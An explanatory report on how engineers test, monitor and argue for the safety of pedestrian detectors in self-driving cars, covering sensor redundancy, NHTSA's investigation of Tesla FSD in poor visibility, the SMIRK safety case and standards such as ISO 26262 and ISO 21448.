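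In the letter test with separate training data, each network was wrong about 10.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of the letters. With a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5%, so the second network fails on more than 60% of the letters the first gets wrong. Two pedestrian systems with a correlation of 0.6, each missing one person in 1,000, would both miss the same six people in 10,000, so adding the second system would remove only 40% of the first system's misses.

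Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but fell far short of the savings that independence would allow. The researchers caution that these results don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit do. Mobileye's subsystems may well have a lower correlation.

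The company would still have to show that the correlation between the two systems' failures is low enough. The systems fail together about as rarely as the dangerous event that the engineers originally wanted to measure. Gottschalk and colleagues find that ruling out a harmful correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the whole car directly, so the company saves little or no testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about separately written programs at very high reliability.

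The car's own logs can't reveal when both the camera subsystem and the radar and lidar subsystem miss a person, because the log then looks the same as it would for an empty road. If only the camera subsystem misses the person, engineers can find the disagreement between the two subsystems and study it.

### What either-or costs in false alarms

Gottschalk and colleagues point out that accepting a report from any one of a car's networks should also lead to more false alarms. The table assumes that each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one stretch of empty road in 1,000, and that all errors are independent.

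| The car brakes when | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only system reports a person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| either of two systems does | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
| both of two systems do | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| at least two of three systems do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

The two-out-of-three rule, which looks best, loses most of its advantage when errors coincide. If each pair of systems shared 10% of its misses, the car would miss between one and three people in 10,000.

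A car could brake hard when both systems report a person and slow gently when only one does. This would make false alarms less disruptive while still giving the other system time to confirm the report.

Redundancy also ends where the systems merge. The Uber car in Tempe had three kinds of sensor, but all their data went into a single program, which kept reclassifying the woman. Mobileye avoids this fault by having each subsystem build its own model of the surroundings, but a planner with a wrong assumption about pedestrians could still ignore a person both subsystems had detected.

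### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla, by contrast, began switching its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes, but a driver has to watch the road.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that conflicting sensor readings create ambiguity for the software, and that this is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. The Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, adds that Tesla put its own high-resolution radar in some cars and then dropped it, on the grounds that it made the combined signal noisier. The argument has some merit, because a car with two systems needs a rule for disagreements, and either simple rule in the table makes one kind of error more common.

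Tests in the dark also offer some support. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time trials, the Subaru, which uses a pair of cameras and no forward radar, far outperformed the Honda and the Mazda, which combine a camera with radar. Good software with one kind of sensor can beat poor software with two. But the trials didn't include fog or low sun, where the case for radar is strongest.

Musk seems to have been less categorical in private. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), he acknowledged in messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time. The same report says Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

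NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which Tesla's FSD was active and visibility was poor. One of them, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect that glare or airborne dust was impairing the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects there are more such cases, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

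The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In July the agency asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of cameras alone. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the document (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 described the investigation as still under way.

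We can't tell from nine crashes whether radar would have prevented them, because nobody has published a comparable crash rate for similar cars with radar. Tesla may have better evidence. NHTSA has requested its mileage in each driving mode, any comparisons between versions of the system, and any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change in 2021. Even if radar would clearly have helped in these crashes, that benefit might not extend to pedestrians, because radar detects a car ahead much more easily than a person.

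Tesla's record is better on false alarms. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Noticing that the view is bad

The defect NHTSA alleges is the failure of a self-check, not the missing radar. The self-check is software that should detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it when it began removing the radar, and started work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA.

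According to Tesla's analysis, the improved check might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Three out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 70%. Crashes are also a biased sample, because a drive on which the old check worked would be less likely to end in a crash. Tesla also says its "direct photon-counting" method removes the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

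Recognising bad visibility from camera images seems to be hard, as Taylor and colleagues found with fog.

Tesla's check looks for known problems, whereas an out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag any input unlike the training data, including kinds nobody has listed. A common version records the network's internal values for the training images, then measures the distance from a new image's values to the nearest recorded ones. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold.

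This threshold brings back the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Researchers often report how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor wrongly accepts when they set it to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that setting, a monitor that checks 30 images a second would raise 1.5 false alarms per second on ordinary roads. To raise only one an hour, it could flag at most one familiar image in 108,000. A good score at the 95% setting is a poor predictor of how many unfamiliar images the monitor would catch at this stricter setting.

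### Can a monitor learn what it has never seen?

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved in 2022 that no method can learn this task in general. Their reasoning starts from the monitor's overall error. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs is unfamiliar, then in simplified form

$$\text{error} = (1-\alpha) \times (\text{share of familiar inputs flagged}) + \alpha \times (\text{share of unfamiliar inputs accepted})$$

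Suppose a certain grey blur appears in 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and the monitor judges all other images correctly. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the monitor's error is $0.5\alpha$ if it accepts the blur and $0.1(1-\alpha)$ if it flags it. Flagging is therefore better only when more than one input in six is unfamiliar. The training images are all familiar, so they contain no information about $\alpha$, and adding more of them won't show which choice is better.

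The theorem rules out a method whose error approaches the lowest possible under all circumstances as the training set grows. It still allows useful monitors, because an engineer who fears misses more than false alarms could flag the blur every time.

Fang and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when no image could be both familiar and unfamiliar, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show which gaps belong to the familiar kind. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) find similar limits when the monitor only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere, but prove that learning is possible under some realistic conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

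*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) makes that condition precise. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, a monitor can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples are added. The researchers suggest that practical monitors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have properties of this kind.

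A missed pedestrian often doesn't make an image unusual enough for a monitor to reject it. A person 50 pixels tall and 20 wide fills less than 0.1% of a 1280 by 960 image, so a street with a half-hidden child looks almost the same as the street without the child. Comparing images by the network's internal values may not help either. If the network responds to the child as it does to the wall behind, those values will be close to the ones for empty streets, and the monitor will accept the image.

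### A confident miss

Many self-checks examine only what the detector has found. Confidence scores and estimates of uncertainty about position or class apply to boxes the detector has returned. The anomaly filter in SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that researchers built as a demonstration, rejects boxes whose contents look wrong. Such checks can remove false alarms, but they can't catch a pedestrian for whom the detector returned no box.

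Another approach is to run several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This catches a person whom only some of the networks find, but if they all miss the same person, there is no disagreement to detect. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that such shared failures would be common among networks that use the same camera image.

Monitors therefore need another source to compare with the detector's output. The simplest is what the system detected moments earlier. A person who was in plain view half a second ago can't have vanished from an open road, so the monitor should raise an alarm if a track ends where nothing could hide the person. Checking for consistency over time can also expose confusion about labels, and the repeated relabelling in Tempe would have been ample reason to slow down. But these checks work only after the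 system has detected something.

Comparing sensors can reveal a person the camera missed. If lidar detects a solid object in the lane where the camera network detects nothing, the car can brake without first identifying the object. A detailed map allows a similar check on visibility. If the map shows a lamp post 60 metres ahead and the camera can't detect it, the camera probably can't detect a pedestrian at that distance either.

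Engineers can also require the car to have evidence that the road is empty before it proceeds. The car treats a patch of road as clear only if its sensors can see the surface there, much as the robot in the experiment by Dixit and colleagues stayed out of space it hadn't yet observed. A person standing on the road hides some of its surface, so the car isn't free to proceed even if its detector fails to recognise them. However, puddles, snow and crests also hide the surface, and each can slow the car unnecessarily.

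### Driving no faster than the sensors can clear

A car can limit the harm from a miss by moving slowly enough to stop within the distance it knows to be clear. If $d$ is that distance, $t$ the time from detection to braking and $a$ the deceleration, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Suppose a parked van hides a child until the car is 12 metres away. If the car takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s², it can stop in time from at most about 36 km/h. The table also shows how many images, at 30 a second, the detector could miss before a collision becomes unavoidable.

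| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Images the detector can miss | Speed at impact if it misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | 37 | no collision |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 10 | no collision |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 0 | 21 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 0 | 40 km/h |

Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h more than triples the number of images the detector can miss. It also helps if the detector never finds the child, because a car at 20 km/h has 16% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

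The calculation assumes that the child is already in the road when the car first detects them, and a child who runs out later leaves less room. If the car passes the van with two metres to spare and the child runs at 2.8 metres per second, the child reaches the car's path in 0.71 seconds. The car is certain to stop in time or get past first only if $v \le 2a(0.71 - t)$, which limits it to about 11 km/h. With one metre to spare, the child arrives before the car has begun to brake, so no speed gives that guarantee. A car that had to be certain of avoiding a hidden child would have to crawl past every parked vehicle, so its designers must decide how likely a hidden child has to be before the car slows down, and by how much it should slow. It is sensible to assume a higher likelihood near schools, ice-cream vans and double-parked cars.

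The same formula gives a speed limit for fog. If the car can detect a pedestrian only 30 metres away, it should drive no faster than 62 km/h on a dry road, or 49 km/h on a wet one where it can brake at just 4 m/s². The detection distance has to hold for people who are hard to detect, such as somebody in a dark coat, not only for cars with their lights on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, which is close to what this calculation needs. Tesla appears to be moving in this direction, since 试驾备忘录 reports that the FSD version released in November 2026 changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

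A speed limit of this kind depends on the car detecting that its sensing range has shrunk, which the cars in the crashes NHTSA reviewed failed to do.

When the car does notice, it needs a safe way to respond. A driver-assistance system hands control to the driver, who needs time to react. If that takes the three seconds Pai allows for pilots, a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in the meantime, so a warning just before impact comes too late. A driverless car has to slow down or pull over by itself, using whatever still works. According to Mobileye, separate subsystems have the further advantage that the car can continue safely on one when the other fails.

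Stopping also carries risk, particularly in fog, where the next driver may not see the stationary car. If a monitor wrongly triggered a stop once every 100 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 100 unnecessary stops daily. When the remaining sensors still show a clear stretch of road, slowing to a speed at which the car can stop within that stretch will often be safer than stopping in the lane.

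## How is a safety case for a pedestrian detector built, and does it hold?

Tests, proofs, calibration and second sensors each support only part of the claim that a car will detect people in time. Engineers combine them in a safety case, where they have to explain how the parts together support the whole claim.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a *claim*, for example that a system fails to detect a pedestrian in time on at most one approach in 10,000. An *argument* is the reasoning for why a set of smaller claims would establish it, and *evidence*, such as a test report, supports each of the smallest claims. The *context* defines what the claim covers, including the vehicle and its operational design domain. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without supporting it, for example that the brakes work.

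Suppose the engineers argue that the system meets the limit because it does so by day and by night, and attach a test report for each. Both reports may be correct and the claim still false, because neither covers dusk. A reviewer could easily miss this gap in a pile of test reports, but is more likely to find it in a written argument.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. They also reuse successful arguments as *patterns*, with blanks for the details of the next system. The University of York publishes such patterns for machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a piece of the argument.

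| Stage | What the engineers do | What they then argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet | The component meets them in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits, such as a miss rate | The limits express what the vehicle needs |
| 3. Data | Collect separate images for development, internal tests and verification | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
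| 4. Learning | Choose, train and test a network | The network and its settings suit the task |
| 5. Verification | Test the finished network on images that played no part in its development | The network meets its limits |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network in the vehicle and monitor it in service | It still meets the vehicle's requirements there |

In the finished tree, the top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. Below it, one branch covers development and another covers deployment. The development branch contains two claims, that the measurable limits are the right ones and that the network meets them. The second claim divides into performance, such as the miss rate, and robustness, such as finding people in any posture. Test results support the claims at the ends of the branches. Side arguments about the data and the training give reviewers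 more reason to trust those results.

The safety case needs a deployment branch because the network may change when engineers install it. For example, the car's computer may store the weights less precisely than the developers' machines (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The engineers then have to repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

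Engineers using AMLAS take the safety requirements from the vehicle's designers as correct. If those requirements leave out a danger, the engineers can complete all six stages without noticing, so the designers must justify the requirements in a separate safety case for the whole vehicle.

### SMIRK, a public example

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The team, from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies, also published the code and images.

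SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, and if the car is due to hit one within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small detector trained on simulated images. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly filter checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the detection passes this filter and a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians who appear to be in midair.

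The filter is a network that compresses the picture to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because the network was trained on pictures of people, it should rebuild other objects badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.

The team chose a very simple operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

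The hazard analysis covered missed pedestrians and needless braking. It rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because a driver can brake, and needless braking as barely controllable, because a driver can do nothing to counteract it.

The team adapted most of its requirements from the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues and added limits on misses and false alarms. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in several requirements.

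Eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue each walked or ran along 616 routes. The team used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not helped develop the network, led the verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with filter | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
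|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| False alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The miss rate of 0.28% comes from 173 misses in 61,845 images. Some of those images showed no pedestrian, and leaving them out raises the rate to 0.30%. The largest error in a person's position was 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50. With the filter on, SMIRK detected a child in 99.4% of images where the child was within 80 metres, although the detector's training images included no children.

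Without the filter, the detector raised too many false alarms in both tests, mostly because it mistook simple shapes such as cones and pyramids for people. With the filter, it met every limit in the table, and the team concluded that SMIRK satisfied all its requirements.

One of those conclusions depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the team checked the results against a limit of 3%. The verification result was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

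### The construction worker

Within 50 metres, the filter cut false alarms from 186 to 13 in the internal test and raised misses only from 173 to 193. In verification, it cut false alarms from 178 to 21 but raised misses from 165 to 2,927, adding nearly 18 misses for every false alarm it removed.

Men accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, and the only man in the verification images was a construction worker. The team had trained the filter on two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so the filter probably reconstructed the worker's clothes badly and SMIRK rejected him as an anomaly.

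The paper's tables allow an estimate of his miss rate within 50 metres, which the paper doesn't report. Subtracting the misses for the woman and the child from the total leaves about 2,600 for him. All the pedestrian figures followed the same routes, so he appeared in about 29,000 images at that range. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit.

The overall result of 3.2% met the limit because the woman and the child had very few misses. The team checked the child separately, which it treated as the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. With the filter on, the construction worker's miss rate was about ten times as high. The team's log of known errors covers distant children, partly visible people and the filter's unreliability at close range, but it doesn't mention the construction worker.

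His misses matter even more because SMIRK is designed to ignore an object once the filter has rejected it, whatever later images show. One bad image could therefore cause an encounter miss.

SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Reviewers from the partner organisations anticipated the right problem when they added this requirement during a formal inspection. The team then tested SMIRK against it on groups defined by sex, age, speed, distance and visibility, but not by clothing.

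### People at the edge of the image

SMIRK also did badly with people it classed as occluded. In the internal test, which had 778 images of them, the detector found 78%, or 76% with the filter. In verification, which had 1,031, it found 84%, or 78% with the filter. These images account for nearly all of the detector's misses within 50 metres (169 of 173 in the internal test).

The team called a pedestrian "occluded" if their box touched the edge of the image, because the simulated road has nothing to hide behind. The camera's view is 45 degrees wide, so ten metres ahead it extends only about four metres to either side. The misses therefore involve people entering or leaving the view close to the car. The test doesn't show whether SMIRK would detect a child behind a parked van, a situation its operational design domain excludes.

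The detector missed 22% of these people in the internal test but still met the 7% limit, because they appeared in only about 1% of the images within 50 metres. If the test had included more of them, the same detector would have failed.

### What the simulated drives add

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in every scenario and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. Both count as passes because SMIRK only had to brake to pass the test.

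SMIRK also ignored every simple shape in 13 further scenarios. It passed all 38 again after the team randomly changed the scenarios' numerical settings by up to 10%.

The 25 pedestrian scenarios represent 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. The team chose them with a common technique that ensures every pair of values occurs together at least once. These scenarios can reveal a fault that needs two conditions, such as a child and a fast car, but may miss one that needs three.

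The scenarios don't cover all the pairs either. Six appearances and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them. The construction worker appears in four scenarios but never starts in the middle of the road or meets a car in the fastest speed range.

Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of dangerous encounters, 25 passes would only rule out failure rates above about 11% at 95% confidence. The passes are better evidence that the parts of SMIRK work together, which tests on single images can't show.

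### Which claim does the evidence support?

Borg and colleagues argue that they have enough evidence that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its operational design domain. Their results support the narrower claim that, in this simulator, the detector without its filter finds an upright, fully visible person within 50 metres in nearly every image. The claim about the complete component, with its filter, is weaker because of the construction worker.

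The number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verification data contain 208,884 images but only three human figures, and little in the background changes except the clouds. Even if those figures were a random sample of the kinds of people a car meets, and the detector made no mistakes on them, it could still fail on 63% of kinds. The team would have learned more about missed pedestrians from a few images each of a hundred different people.

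The safety case also leaves the radar largely unexamined. SMIRK looks for a pedestrian only after the radar has reported an object, so if the radar misses a person, the result is an encounter miss however good the detector is. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures could have changed the system results.

RISE limits the safety case to the new problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development meets the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. It also warns against ever using SMIRK in a real car.

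For driverless cars, the most important assumption in SMIRK's safety case is that a human is driving. If the filter rejects a real pedestrian, the driver is expected to brake, and the safety case uses this to justify accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Uber made a similar choice in Tempe, but its operator was looking down before the crash. Engineers who reused this argument for a driverless car would have to rate missed pedestrians as uncontrollable and would probably have to redesign the filter.

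### Where does 7% come from?

The AMLAS guidance gives an accuracy of "at least 0.93" as an example of a performance requirement, and states that its examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues adopted 93% as SMIRK's required accuracy within 80 metres, and set the remaining 7% as the highest miss rate within 50 metres. A detector could meet that limit if it never found 7 in every 100 people but always found everyone else. The team reports checking the 93% figure in a feasibility study and in the simulated drives, but didn't derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

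Pai, by contrast, derived an acceptable failure rate per image from an acceptable rate per flight. To do the same for SMIRK, the team would have needed to know how often people step in front of such cars and how often drivers fail to react. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing acceptable risk on existing systems, standards or the judgement of experts and users, and they expect the vehicle's designers to supply it. Paterson and colleagues still list how to choose precise limits for learned components as an open question.

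### Looking only for support

Safety engineers disagree about whether safety cases improve safety. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, argued in 2011 that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, and start early enough to change the design.

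The loss of a British military aircraft is a problem for her critics. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger of fire. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported their work without properly checking it.

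Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. His findings are strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but they don't show that the same organisations would have found the fault without one.

SMIRK's team was far more open than this, and included its own log of known errors. But even careful teams can be subject to confirmation bias. The Infotiv engineers tested the network on new images, then concluded that it met the requirements "based on the same argumentation as for the internal test results". Independent testers who ask the same questions as the developers are likely to overlook the same problems. Readers can work out the miss rate for the construction worker only because the team published its detailed results, so publication can be a useful form of independent review.

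### Writing down the doubts

One way to counter confirmation bias is to include objections, called *defeaters*, in the safety case. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is correct. For the claim that SMIRK finds pedestrians whatever their appearance, a reviewer might write "unless the filter rejects people in unusual clothes". The engineers must then answer the objection with new evidence, change the system or narrow the claim.

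SMIRK's developers could have answered this defeater by calculating a miss rate for each figure with the filter on. The worker's 9% miss rate would have refuted the claim. They could then have trained the filter on more kinds of clothing and tested it on workers who were not in the training data, because retesting it on the same worker would show only that it had learned to accept him.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to *Assurance 2.0*, an approach they proposed in 2020. Engineers must look for doubts and record how they resolved each one. The case is complete when no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision. Engineers also assess how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

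The four simulated drives with the construction worker illustrate this. Suppose one engineer thinks SMIRK fails to brake for him in 1% of approaches, and another thinks it fails in 9%. The probability of four passes is

$$0.99^4 \approx 0.96 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.91^4 \approx 0.69.$$

The passes are only 1.4 times as probable under the first view as under the second, so they are weak evidence for the first. A hundred passes would be about 4,600 times as probable under the first view.

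Defeaters help only if somebody thinks of them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to generate them with large language models. This could turn up more objections, but people would still have to judge which ones matter.

### How sure can anyone be of the whole?

A safety case may contain strong evidence for each small claim and still leave considerable doubt about the top one. AMLAS requires 34 documents, data sets and other items for a single component. Suppose the argument depends on 20 claims, and the engineers are 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the engineers can be only 82% sure that all 20 claims are true. In the worst case, they can be only 80% sure. To guarantee 99% confidence that all 20 are true, they would need to be 99.95% sure of each.

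Nobody can defend a figure like 99.95% for a claim such as "the training data are complete". Engineers can measure some parts of the case, such as the miss rate on a random sample, but they have to judge the rest. For example, the SMIRK team based the mix of pedestrians in its data on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, where men are 57% of those killed, then increased the share of women to reduce possible bias, ending with 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. Other engineers could reasonably have used data on all pedestrian accidents instead, in which children and young people make up 27%.

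The weakest claim in a long safety case can also be hard to notice among many well-supported ones. Reviewers can ask which claim, if false, would make a collision most likely, and concentrate on the evidence for it. For SMIRK, that might be the assumption that the driver will brake.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at one point in time, but both change. Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. While the vehicle is running, software checks whether the component still meets its requirements, and switches to another component or mode if it doesn't. Over a longer period, people check whether the requirements themselves are still right.

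Using a system can reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer from tissue images. After doctors began using it, its developers learned that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had not considered this hazard during design, so they returned to the first stage and revised the hazard analysis.

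When human reviewers or a slower network find a pedestrian in a company's recordings that the detector missed, the engineers should identify which claims in the safety case the miss contradicts. If the detector missed a construction worker, for example, they would re-examine the claims about appearance, data and the filter. The company also has to decide beforehand which findings would make it take the cars off the road, or it may keep revising the safety case while the danger continues.

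### Cases for cars without a separate detector

AMLAS suits a detector with labelled images and a measurable output. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS mainly concerns conventional networks, not generative systems such as large language models. But some newer driving systems have no separate detector, and others use a language model.

End-to-end driving models differ in how much an engineer can inspect. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes some that turn camera images directly into driving actions, and others that also learn to detect objects as a side task. Liao and colleagues note that recent models increasingly produce detections, tracks and maps as intermediate steps in planning.

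If a model doesn't output a list of detections, its engineers can't measure a miss rate per image. They can instead simulate the same drive with and without a pedestrian and check whether the car brakes for the person. This measures misses per encounter directly, which is an advantage over SMIRK's image tests. But each simulated encounter gives one result instead of dozens, and when the car doesn't brake, the engineers can't easily tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged where the pedestrian was going.

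A driving model that draws boxes as a side task may calculate the boxes and the driving actions separately from the same internal values. The boxes seem to make the model easier to examine, but a correct box around a child doesn't prove that the child affected the driving, so the safety case needs evidence for that link too.

Some researchers try to make the basis for a model's decisions easier to check. *SafeDrive* (2026) criticises methods that score the overall safety of each planned path without modelling why the path is safe, and proposes a model that considers the car's interaction with individual objects. A reviewer could then check whether a particular pedestrian was among those objects.

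*UniSTPA* (2025) extends hazard analysis to every stage of an end-to-end model's life, from data collection to deployment, and to the layers inside the network. In a study of a highway driving function, the method uncovered badly designed scenes, biases in how the system combines its sensors, and flaws within the model. Such analysis can supply defeaters, but engineers still need tests to measure how often each problem causes the detector to miss a pedestrian.

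Vision-language-action models create a further problem because they also follow instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues developed two argument patterns for such models, one to argue that the model rejects dangerous instructions and one to argue that it accepts safe ones. They applied both patterns to SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in a simulator, in nine situations such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection.

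The patterns focus on instructions, and a separate claim states that SimLingo processes camera information properly. But the model can refuse to reverse towards a person only if it has detected that person. So evidence that it rejects dangerous instructions in general would not be enough without evidence about missed pedestrians.

The procedure Yu and colleagues propose also illustrates Leveson's objection. Its steps are to break the top claim into smaller ones, then search the system's documents for evidence to support each. This can expose claims that have no evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to look for evidence against the others.

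Public evidence for the safety of end-to-end models still consists mostly of benchmark results, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. The paper predicts that practical systems will need additional software to monitor or limit what the model does. Engineers could then base part of the safety case on that software, whose rules they can write down.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) tests this idea. Its guard checks the model's commands against traffic-safety rules, each of which limits throttle, brake or steering. In simulations of unusual situations, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% and increased the task completion rate by 15%, without retraining.

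The rules are much easier to examine than the network, but the guard gets its information about the scene from the driving model. If that information omits a pedestrian, the guard won't brake for them. The engineers would need to measure how often this happens, or give the guard a separate sensor and test that instead.

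## What evidence do road regulators and driverless-car companies accept?

Engineers usually organise a vehicle's safety case around published standards. Four of these deal with different reasons why a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian.

### A detector can miss without a fault

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in situations where that could happen, and whether a driver could control it. The combined rating determines how strict the development process must be. At the strictest level, the usual target allows random hardware failures to cause a dangerous event at most once in 100 million hours.

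ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip that changes some of a detector's weights so that it stops finding pedestrians. Engineers following the standard would add checks to catch this. But a detector can also miss a pedestrian when every chip works and the program is exactly the one the engineers released. If the network gives a crouching child a pedestrian score of 0.08, nothing has malfunctioned, because the network has no written specification of a pedestrian and the engineers can't point to a line of code that departs from one. A company could therefore follow ISO 26262 fully and still sell a car that misses the child every time.

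ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written for such cases. It covers hazards from systems that work as built but don't perform well enough, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances that expose a weakness, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. For engineers who had never tested reflective strips, a person wearing them at night was an unknown hazardous scenario. Kidd and Spivey's tests made it known, so engineers can address it by retraining the detector, adding a sensor or restricting where the system operates.

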